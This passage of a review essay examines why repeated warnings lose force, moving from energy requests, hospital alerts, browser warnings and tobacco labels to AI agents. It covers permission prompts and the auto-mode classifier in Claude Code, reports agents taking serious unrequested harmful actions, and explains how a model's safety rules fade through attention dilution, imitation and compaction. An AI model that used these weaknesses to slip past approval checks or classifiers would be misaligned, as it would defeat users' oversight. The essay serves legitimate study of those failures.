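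The reports differed from the Kyoto request in several ways, any of which could explain why their effect lasted. They contained new figures about the household and arrived much less often. They also let people save energy at whatever hours suited them, and a lower bill gave some reward for doing so. A Kyoto household was asked to cut back during the hours when it most wanted cooling or heating, and using less for three hours at the ordinary price saved it very little money.

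### A second message to late payers

Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Incentives in Credit Card Debt Repayment*, tested a text message that was closer to an ethics reminder. The recipients were customers of an Indonesian Islamic bank who had missed a credit card payment and had two days left before the bank reported them to the national credit registry. The message quoted the Prophet Muhammad: "non-repayment of debts by someone who is able to repay is an injustice". It lowered the share of customers who missed the deadline by 4.4 percentage points, from 66 percent in the control group. An ordinary reminder sent at the same time made no detectable difference. Neither did a quotation from the same religious text that was unrelated to debt but just as new to the customers, so the moral claim seems to have mattered more than the novelty.

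Later, 898 customers who had received the moral message fell behind again. The bank sent the same message again to 448 of them and no moral message to the other 450. The share who missed the deadline was 4.1 percentage points lower among those who got the second message, but with so few customers this could easily be chance (p = 0.175). When Bursztyn and colleagues combined the two experiments and adjusted for differences between the customers, they estimated that the first message lowered the share by 4.5 points and the second by 4.3. These estimates are so uncertain that the second message may have had no effect or twice the effect of the first.

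Even a precise estimate would not show whether customers habituate to such messages. About 40 percent of these customers had last seen the message two months earlier, and the rest between eight and fourteen months earlier. Kyoto households recovered after about three months without requests, so most of the bank's customers had time to recover too. A test of habituation would need several messages close together, but a bank that writes only to late payers rarely has occasion to send them that way.

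### When a reminder describes wrongdoing

Ethics reminders often include examples of misconduct, and repeating these examples may make the misconduct seem less wrong. Daniel Effron's *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, in which participants judged a wrongdoing less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had read a description of it before.

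Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested outside the laboratory whether repeated exposure makes wrongdoing seem less unethical. For 15 days, they texted 607 online workers five headlines a day, including invented stories of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, the participants rated how unethical 16 wrongdoings were on a scale from 0 to 100. They had already read about eight of them, and the other eight were new. The new ones averaged 80.9 and the repeated ones 79.4.

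The difference grew with repetition, but more and more slowly. According to the fitted estimate, each doubling of the number of views lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, so a headline seen 16 times would score about 2.2 points lower than one seen once. Participants felt less angry about the repeated wrongdoings and found them less unusual. Statistically, feeling less angry accounted for most of the effect, and seeing the wrongdoings as less unusual accounted for a smaller part. Participants also thought the repeated stories more likely to be true, so the lenient ratings didn't come from disbelief.

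Changing the source or wording does not seem to prevent this. The online supplement to *Affective and Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025), a study of wrongdoings that "go viral", describes an experiment in which 1,003 people read several headlines about the same wrongdoing, each from a different news outlet. They still rated the familiar wrongdoings 1.9 points lower than new ones. In another experiment, 807 people read identical headlines that different social media users appeared to have shared, and the difference was 3.1 points. These results fit Sokolov's point about habituation to meaning.

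Repetition no longer made people judge wrongdoing more leniently when Brady and Effron showed them that each repeated act had drawn over a million negative reactions. People still felt less strongly the second time, but seeing that so many others condemned the act apparently made up for it. This gives companies that want to use real cases in ethics reminders a reason to report how colleagues or customers reacted as well as what the offender did. Repeating the rule may also be safer than repeating the violation, particularly if repetition makes violations seem common. But these experiments measured what people thought of others' conduct, and a shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale may have no effect on what they do themselves.

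### A worn-out appeal or a costly act

The decline in Kyoto looks like habituation, but it might also have occurred because saving electricity was unpleasant and nothing rewarded it. In that case, people would have noticed the fifteenth message as clearly as the first but been less willing to sit in the heat again.

*Do the Right Thing* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2014) shows experimentally that the effect of a moral message can fade even if the message is not repeated. In the experiment, 320 students played a game for 20 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Both players received 10 points per round and decided how many to put into a joint account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.4 and split it equally between the two players. If both contributed everything, each ended with 14 points, and if neither contributed, each kept 10. If one contributed everything and the other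 nothing, the contributor ended with 7 and the partner with 17. A player therefore lost 0.3 points for each point contributed, whatever the partner did.

Contributions fell over the first ten rounds, as they usually do in such games. The students then saw a single message. One version defined a moral action as treating others as you would like them to treat you, and explained that this meant contributing all 10 points. The average contribution in the groups that read it rose from 1.1 to 4.4 points. A suggestion to contribute everything, without a moral reason, raised contributions from 1.8 to 3.7, and a blank message raised them from 1.6 to 2.2. By the last rounds, the students who had read a moral message no longer contributed significantly more than the others.

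Habituation to a repeated message can't explain this, because the students read it only once. The cost of contributing and the sight of partners keeping their points are more likely causes. In a second experiment, with 136 students, players could also pay a quarter of a point to take a point away from their partner. Contributions again rose by about 3 points after the moral message, but this time much of the gain lasted. In the final round, contributions were still 62 percent higher than just before the message. The chance to punish was not enough by itself, since players had it during the first ten rounds and contributions still fell.

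Dal Bó and Dal Bó suggest that without punishment, players frustrated with a selfish partner can only respond by giving less. Their further experiments support the idea that people's willingness to give depends on what they expect of others. The moral message had less effect when students knew that any other player had at most a 50% chance of having read it. But it still had some effect on students who knew their partner had seen only a blank message. People in Kyoto may have had similar doubts, since the request gave them no sign that anyone else was saving.

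The Kyoto price group shows that households could keep saving, and that they kept reading messages that arrived in the same way and equally often. This seems to favour the explanation that responses weaken because saving is a burden, since the price group had a reason to keep making the effort. But habituation could produce the same result, because people habituate less to a stimulus that varies or has real consequences, and the price in the message changed from day to day. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, changing a warning's appearance preserved much of people's adherence, although obeying was equally burdensome whether or not the appearance changed. People's responses to a message can therefore certainly weaken for reasons other than the burden of obeying it.

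The recovery in winter doesn't settle the matter either, because people may become willing to make sacrifices again after a rest. It does count against a third possibility, which Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2015) raised in a working paper on the same experiment, *The Persistence of Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*. The paper describes the repeated requests as a test of "hot" and "cold" decisions, where people first react to an event immediately, then decide differently once they have calmed down. If households had calmly concluded in August that saving wasn't worth the discomfort, a familiar request in winter should have worked less well than the first one, unless the new season made them reconsider.

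The burden of complying probably explains more of the decline in Kyoto than habituation does. In the moral repetition experiments, people only had to make judgements, and up to 16 exposures lowered their ratings by only a few percent. The request in Kyoto lost more than half its effect after three messages, and most of the rest after six. The comparison is loose, because a moral judgement and a household's electricity use are very different responses, and people may go on condemning an act long after they have stopped noticing reminders about it.

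A direct test could distinguish habituation to the messages from the burden of acting on them. Researchers could send one group of households frequent notices about the electricity supply that contained no requests, then send that group and a new one their first request to save electricity. Habituation predicts a weaker response from the households that had received the notices, while the burden explanation predicts the same response from both groups. The researchers could also give some households a thermostat that carried out each request automatically unless someone overrode it. If the burden of acting is the main problem, those households should keep saving for much longer.

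## Records of real use: hospital alerts, browser warnings, cigarette labels and AI approval prompts

Most of the people in the experiments so far knew that researchers were studying them. Hospitals and software companies hold records of millions of warnings that people saw in their ordinary work, when a mistake could harm a patient or expose a password. These records are very good for measuring how often people obey a warning, but much worse for explaining why, because habituation, distrust and deliberate refusal look the same in a log. The users and the warnings also change over the years, so people may obey less often for reasons unrelated to repetition.

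### Overrides in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for example about an allergy or a clash with another drug. Doctors can usually override the alert, and usually do. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of clinics in and around New York, cites published override rates of 49 to 96 percent. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes a count of 158,023 allergy alerts over three years, of which doctors overrode 81 percent.

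The override rate has also risen in some places. At two large academic medical centres, staff overrode 83.3 percent of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013. Habituation would predict a rise, but the staff, the drugs and the patients' allergy records will also have changed over those nine years.

A high override rate is weak evidence of habituation because so many alerts are irrelevant. Allergy software often warns about a whole class of drugs when the patient reacted to only one of them, and records sometimes list ordinary side effects as allergies. Doctors who override an alert commonly explain that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. Légat and colleagues found only one study that tracked patient outcomes, and in it overridden allergy alerts seldom led to harm.

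Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed about 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014, and that about 5.5 million of those dismissals were inappropriate. About nine in ten dismissals were therefore appropriate, but the others led to an estimated 196,600 cases of harm.

### Overload or habituation?

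Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. If the cause is overload, clinicians should accept fewer alerts as their work becomes heavier or more complex, and as more of the alerts contain nothing new to them. If the cause is desensitization, which corresponds to habituation, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and then less and less.

The records covered 112 clinicians and 430,803 patient visits between January 2010 and June 2013. They contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a blood test for diabetes, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19 percent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts. That rate could hardly fall further, so the reminders are the better test of whether acceptance falls.

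The table shows how clinicians' acceptance of reminders varied with each of several features of their work, adjusted for the others. A value of 0.70 means the acceptance rate was 30 percent lower.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance rate multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Share of repeated reminders higher by 5 percentage points | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 |
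| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |
| One more illness category per patient | 0.49 | 0.23–1.03 |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 | 1.39–2.64 |

Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more per visit and when more were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient within a year. Seeing more patients made no difference. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports overload, in the form of too many uninformative alerts during complex work. The last row doesn't fit this well, because clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect a factor they couldn't measure, such as having many patients who take several drugs.

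Part of the 30 percent drop may come from limited time, without any loss of attention. A clinician who has time to act on only one reminder per visit will accept a third of them when there are three and a quarter when there are four, a 25 percent fall in the acceptance rate. This still counts as overload, but making the reminders more striking would not help.

Clinicians overrode 87.9 percent of a reminder's later appearances for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9 percent if they had accepted it. This could be habituation, but a clinician who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has no reason to decide again. Overrides may also cause repeats, since a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to come back.

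Ancker and colleagues tested habituation more directly by tracking 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, began with high acceptance that then dropped. As the season went on, more of these patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

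This is decent evidence against a steady decline over months, but it could easily miss faster habituation. In the Brigham Young brain scans, the response fell sharply at the second showing, and a monthly average would hide a drop like that. These clinicians were also already seeing thousands of reminders a year. If habituation to one notice carries over to others that look like it, as it seemed to in the experiment with Batman pictures, a new reminder may already be much less effective the first time clinicians see it, and there would be no early peak.

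At least one study, by Embi and Leonard, did find a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues, who cite that study, also cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. Some fall was inevitable, because removing alerts that nearly everyone overrides lowers the average even if nobody reads the remaining ones more carefully. The drop therefore may not show relief from overload.

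### Habit, and what doctors report

Wang and colleagues studied how doctors came to dismiss a single new alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. From March 2017, the alert prompted doctors to review whether a patient whose urinary catheter had been in for a long time still needed it, since catheters can cause infections. It appeared every time a doctor opened that patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it.

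By the end of 2018, 1,152 doctors had seen the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2 percent of the time. They dismissed 72.5 percent of all alerts in under three seconds and 13 percent in under one second, which is too fast to have read the text that time. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

Wang and colleagues measured habit with a score for each doctor that starts at 0. After each dismissal, the score moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and after any other response it moves the same fraction of the way back towards 0. If the fraction is a tenth, the score is 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher, depending on the fraction. The association held for every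 rank from interns to senior specialists.

It's hard to say how much of this is habit. The score is a running average of a doctor's past choices, so the result mainly shows that doctors who have been dismissing the alert go on dismissing it. The alert's design accounts for some of that pattern, because the alert disappeared once somebody acted on it, so any long run of alerts for one patient has to consist almost entirely of dismissals. A doctor who opened the record to check a blood test might also reasonably have left the catheter to a colleague. Wang and colleagues report an association and make no claim about cause.

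Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said they didn't notice alerts at all, and others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further. Several clicked automatically. Others found it tiring to work out what an alert meant and how to respond.

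A log might show the same override for all of these doctors, but not every override indicates a failure. Many of the doctors who recognised alerts at a glance didn't feel fatigued by them, and some found that an alert they dismissed quickly still prompted a useful thought. Relevance and timing came up often. For example, a reminder about a resuscitation plan is easy to dismiss when the doctor has opened the chart for something else.

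Some doctors said they had started reading alerts again after changing jobs or making a mistake, then gradually returned to their old way of clicking. This closely resembles the laboratory pattern. A serious mistake could act like the strong interrupting stimulus that causes dishabituation, or it could equally restore trust by reminding a doctor that the alerts are sometimes right. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it is weak evidence of how common these experiences are.

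### Browser warnings

Some browser warnings are nearly always right, so studying them avoids the main difficulty with the hospital records. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Malware and phishing warnings, which flag sites that install harmful software or trick visitors into handing over passwords, are very rarely false alarms. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set it up badly.

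The table gives the percentage of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site. The Firefox figure for certificates comes from users of a test version.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| Phishing | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Certificate | 33.0 | 70.2 |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back, which is evidence against the idea that users ignore all warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored warnings much more often. In one by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80 percent of participants clicked through a similar Firefox certificate warning, but more than 40 percent said that being in a laboratory had influenced them.

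Repetition is one possible explanation for the gap between 33 and 70 percent for certificate warnings. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Chrome users may therefore have seen more warnings and paid less attention to each.

But the same difference would widen the gap even if attention never changed. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site after a warning but ignores the warning for a second site, which they visit nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and a clickthrough rate of 50 percent, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90 percent. Chrome also blocked access to certain important sites, such as PayPal, if their certificates failed. People would probably have heeded warnings for those sites, so leaving them out could account for up to 15 of the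 37 points.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that differences in the warnings' design explained between a third and half of the difference in behaviour. They then designed a new warning for Chrome, with simpler text and a bright blue button for returning to safety. To continue, users had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. After Chrome adopted this warning, the share of people who obeyed rose from 37 to 62 percent.

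The surveys that accompanied the redesign found that people still mostly misunderstood the threat. A warning can evidently change what people do without much improving their understanding, by making the safe choice the obvious one. Some of the gain may have come from the warning's novelty, and that part would fade. Still, the 25-point gain shows that low adherence to the old warning was not inevitable, even among users tired of warnings.

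Akhawe and Felt did find behaviour consistent with fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an untrusted issuer, which accounted for 56 percent of certificate warnings. Users clicked through 82 percent of these, compared with 57 percent of warnings about expired certificates, which were less than a third as common. They clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for about half of the expired-certificate warnings.

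These figures combine all users, so they don't show that any one person had grown used to the common warning. Akhawe and Felt suggest another explanation. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer shows the same warning at every visit, so regular visitors expect it, but a certificate that has just expired on a familiar site surprises them.

Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, just after they saw a real warning, why they had obeyed or ignored it. Users gave varied reasons that depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. This is good evidence that many people who click through have a reason, even if it's a mistaken one. The survey probably understates habituation, though, because someone who dismisses warnings automatically may invent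 a reason when asked, or dismiss the survey too.

Chrome's developers now try to limit repeated warnings from the start. In October 2026, Chrome began to ask all users by default before connecting to a public site over HTTP, an older protocol that leaves traffic open to tampering (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Previously, it only labelled such sites "Not Secure", which people could easily overlook.

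Warning about every such connection would have interrupted people constantly. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, explain that Chrome instead warns about a site only if the user hasn't visited it recently. In a trial, half of users saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three. The low rate should help if repetition is the problem, and warning less about familiar sites should also reduce the number of warnings that users have good reason to ignore. However, the trial figures don't measure whether users heed the warnings they see.

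### Cigarette packs

Tobacco law requires warnings to change, which in effect makes them polymorphic. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, calls for rotating health warnings on packs. Under the European Union's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014, a picture and a text warning must cover 65 percent of the front and back. The directive has 14 text warnings, with three sets of matching pictures, and the set in use changes each year.

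Someone who smokes a pack of twenty a day and looks at the pack each time sees a warning about 7,300 times a year, or over 500 times for each of 14 pictures. Each picture then disappears for two years, which is ample time for spontaneous recovery, but the smoker keeps reading the same text beside a different picture.

The International Tobacco Control surveys have followed smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States since 2002. They suggest that new warnings lose some of their initial effect, and that large warnings with pictures stay effective for longer than small text warnings. But smokers whom the warnings persuade to quit are no longer smokers at the next survey, which leaves those the warnings affected least. The average response could therefore fall even if no individual smoker's response did. The countries also differed in other ways, including taxes and smoking bans.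 To measure the benefit of new pictures, researchers would need to compare smokers who receive them with similar smokers who keep the old ones over the same period.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Programmers who work with AI agents can now face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's behalf. It originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend.

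A high approval rate, like a high override rate in a hospital, is hard to interpret by itself. If 5 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of all commands, and someone who clicked "yes" to everything would approve 100 percent. Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people approve reflexively, and points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. These rejections show that users are willing to object, but people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disagreeing with the proposed approach.

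A controlled test gives much clearer evidence, because the right answer was known. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

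Habituation would produce that decline, but so would tiredness or learning from 50 harmless prompts that danger is rare. If some testers went through more prompts than others, those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

Even early in a session, about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command, so preventing all of the later decline would still have left most of the failures. The testers may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work. They may also have cared less than usual because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk.

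Besides approving prompts carelessly, many users have turned off some or all of them. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Participants in most warning experiments can't turn the warnings off, so those experiments don't measure this effect of asking too often.

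Anthropic responded by taking most decisions away from the user. In March it introduced auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), in which a separate AI classifier checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the testers' study, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

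Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and only flagged sessions were included.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users of auto mode will have less recent practice at reviewing. They may read a rare prompt more carefully than one they see a hundred times a day, or assume that the classifier has already caught anything serious.

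## Why an instruction in a model's context could lose force

A repeated warning leaves a trace in a person's brain that fades over days without the warning. Nothing comparable happens in a language model during a conversation, because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed and the model calculates each new token from the text in its context. If a user returns to a chat after a month and the company still runs the same model, the model starts from the same text, so every possible reply has the same probability as before. A pause therefore can't restore an instruction's force unless the software changes the text in the meantime.

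A language model could habituate even with fixed parameters. Smart and colleagues trace habituation to a fading memory combined with a fixed nonlinear rule, and a language model could have both, with the text serving as the memory. For example, it might have learned from human writing that people respond less to the fifth reminder than to the first, and reproduce that pattern. This kind of habituation would depend entirely on what the context contains, so recovery would require a stretch of text without reminders, and the passage of time alone would have no effect.

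An instruction could also lose force in at least four other ways, none of which requires a response to wear out through repetition.

### Dilution of attention

Most language models are transformers, networks that gather information from earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. Large models run this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, in each of many layers. For each new token, a head gives every token in the context a positive weight, which is larger for tokens that match what the head is computing. It divides each weight by the total, so the shares add up to 100 percent, and averages the tokens' information in those proportions. Because the total is fixed, each added token reduces the shares of the others.

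As an idealised example, suppose a rule takes up 50 tokens, each with 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. The rule's total weight is 50 × 20 = 1,000. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens, its share is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50 percent. The table shows how the share falls as the context grows, and what happens with ten copies of the rule.

| Other tokens in the context | Share of one copy | Share of ten copies |
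|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9% |

Repetition strengthens the rule here, which is the opposite of what habituation would do.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this kind of fading in open models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and tracked how much the model's internal state differed between the two as the text went on. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, it shrank roughly as *t*<sup>−0.55</sup> to *t*<sup>−0.7</sup>, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. At those rates, ten times as much text leaves 20 to 28 percent of the difference. The difference faded about as fast when the prompts were unrelated sentences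 as when they differed by one word.

Xiang tested whether dilution was the cause by raising the attention weights on the prompt just enough to offset the growing context. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, this changed the exponent in the deepest layer measured from −0.65 to −0.25, and tuning the correction for each head brought it almost to zero. This is good evidence that dilution causes the fading in these models, although the per-head correction also made the model far worse at predicting text.

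Increasing a model's attention to an instruction can also change its behaviour. Xiang told a model with half a billion parameters to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A moderate boost to the instruction raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. Xiang also reports a side effect of boosting in a larger model, where the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

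A rule's share of attention is still not a reliable measure of how closely the model follows it. Some tokens, often the first in the context, draw a lot of attention while contributing little information, and for this reason Xiang found attention to the prompt a misleading guide to the prompt's influence. Later tokens also absorb some of the rule's information and pass it on, so the rule may affect the output even when it receives little attention itself. And for a clear instruction, a 1 percent share may be plenty.

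The fixed factor of 20 in the example is also unrealistic. In the early layers of the trained 160-million-parameter model, the largest attention weight at a typical position was more than ten million times the smallest. With such a range, a head could give nearly all its attention to 50 tokens among 100,000. A model might therefore learn to pick out a rule whenever it applies, however long the context. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, a study of agents that overlook safety rules from many turns earlier. Adding text can change all the weights, so the rule's share of attention could rise if its own total weight grows or the weight of everything else shrinks. Even if neither happens, inferring behaviour from attention requires a further assumption.

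The content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that the number of tokens, rather than the number of turns, predicted violations. In two models, however, neutral filler reduced compliance much less than descriptions of cloud-computing tools of similar length.

Repeating a rule ten times may also have much less than ten times the effect of stating it once. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured the probability that models assigned to the same noun afterwards. Directly after the repetitions, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. Inside a new sentence, it typically rose over the first few copies and then fell. By the thirtieth copy it was below its peak in all 13 models, by an average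 of 14 to 73 percent depending on the model. In the text-generating models that Wang examined more closely, each copy received less attention as copies accumulated, but the block as a whole received more, even as its effect shrank.

Wang's result looks something like habituation, since the response falls with repetition. But the same block of words still strongly raised the noun's probability right next to the block, which doesn't fit a response that has simply worn out. Wang took the idea from research on words that seem to lose their meaning when people repeat them, but doesn't claim to have found an equivalent of human fatigue. A string of identical nouns is also very different from a rule that the software restates every few thousand tokens.

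### Imitation of earlier replies

Xiang also let models write their own continuations. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier that read only the latest few words could still tell which of two languages the prompt had used, with 81 percent accuracy for one model and 84 percent for another, where guessing would give 50. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre in the prompt. Inside the model, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word, so the language probably lasted because the first generated tokens were in it and each later token continued that text.

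A model can keep following a rule by copying its own earlier replies, if following the rule leaves visible text in them. When every reply so far begins with "STATUS:", the next one probably will too, even if the original instruction has little influence left. A rule against including something gives the model a weaker pattern to copy. This may be why one of the models that Gamage tested kept including a required incident number after it had started using forbidden bullet points.

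Models also imitate their own earlier failures. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn, so length alone did them little harm, but their accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

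*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on harder problems. When the context contained mistakes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about 38 percent worse in mathematics and 40 percent worse in coding. Performance fell further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of imitation in the attention of agents that played games and carried out web tasks. While producing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model gave unusually high attention to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the context grew, attention to earlier replies rose steadily and attention to the system prompt fell. When Wan and colleagues cleared most of the history at regular intervals, the average score of one model,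 Qwen3-8B, across eight tasks rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9. Adding a summary of the deleted text gave 68.8, so the benefit seems to come mainly from removing the old replies. These scores don't show whether the agents followed rules, because an agent can succeed at a task while breaking one.

If models imitate their own failures, a reminder that doesn't work could make the next one weaker. Suppose the software inserts a reminder and the model breaks the rule anyway. The context now contains an example of a reminder followed by a violation, and after three such examples a fourth is a natural continuation. An observer who saw each reminder work less well than the last might call it habituation. This is an inference from experiments on sums and wrong answers, but a researcher could test it by editing the history as Sinha and colleagues did. The researcher would keep the reminders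 and replace the violations with compliant replies. The next reminder should then work well if imitation is the cause, but it should still be weak if the cause is habituation, which depends on the number of reminders.

Training can make models less likely to imitate earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, so the models worked on each turn more independently. Nam and colleagues trained models on chats containing deliberate mistakes, and these models did 43 to 60 percent better in bad contexts than models given ordinary training of the same type. Results from models without such training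 may therefore overstate the problem for newer models.

Dilution and imitation don't necessarily push a model ever further from its instructions. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, over about ten turns. Each model's gap fluctuated around its own level instead of growing without limit, and restating the goal lowered that level. However, ten turns is short, and part of the evidence is weak. Large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn, which Dongre and colleagues take as a sign that something pulls the model back, but random fluctuation alone would produce the same tendency.

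### Loss through summarising

Every model has a maximum context length, and a long agent task can exceed it. The software then has to cut or compress old text. In compaction, a model writes a summary that replaces the original history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rely on such summaries.

A summary can easily keep the task but lose the conditions attached to it. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails but omits a constraint the user had placed on how to do it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as it dropped specifications of what to build.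 The summaries left out some rules that the agent couldn't recover from disk, while keeping material it could have read again there.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from dilution. A diluted rule is still in the context, so extra attention could restore its effect, whereas a deleted rule has to be added again. After a deletion, adherence should fall suddenly at compaction, though not necessarily to zero, because the model may follow the rule by default or imitate compliant replies that are still in the context. But if a study averages sessions compacted at different points, the sudden drops will blur into a smooth decline that looks like dilution.

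Compaction may strengthen a rule that survives it by removing competing text and old mistakes. If the software doesn't summarise the system prompt, the rules in it are safe, and the rules most at risk are those a user typed in the middle of the conversation.

### More chances to break the rule

A long task also gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule. Suppose the agent has a constant 2 percent chance of breaking the rule each time it applies. The probability of at least one violation is then 64 percent after 50 occasions (1 − 0.98^50) and 87 percent after 100. A study that counts sessions with at least one violation would find that their share rises steeply with task length, even though adherence on each occasion stayed at 98 percent.

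The same arithmetic applies to people. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, students rejected 87 percent of risky apps at the start. Even if that rate had held, a student who encountered ten risky apps would have had a 75 percent chance of installing at least one.

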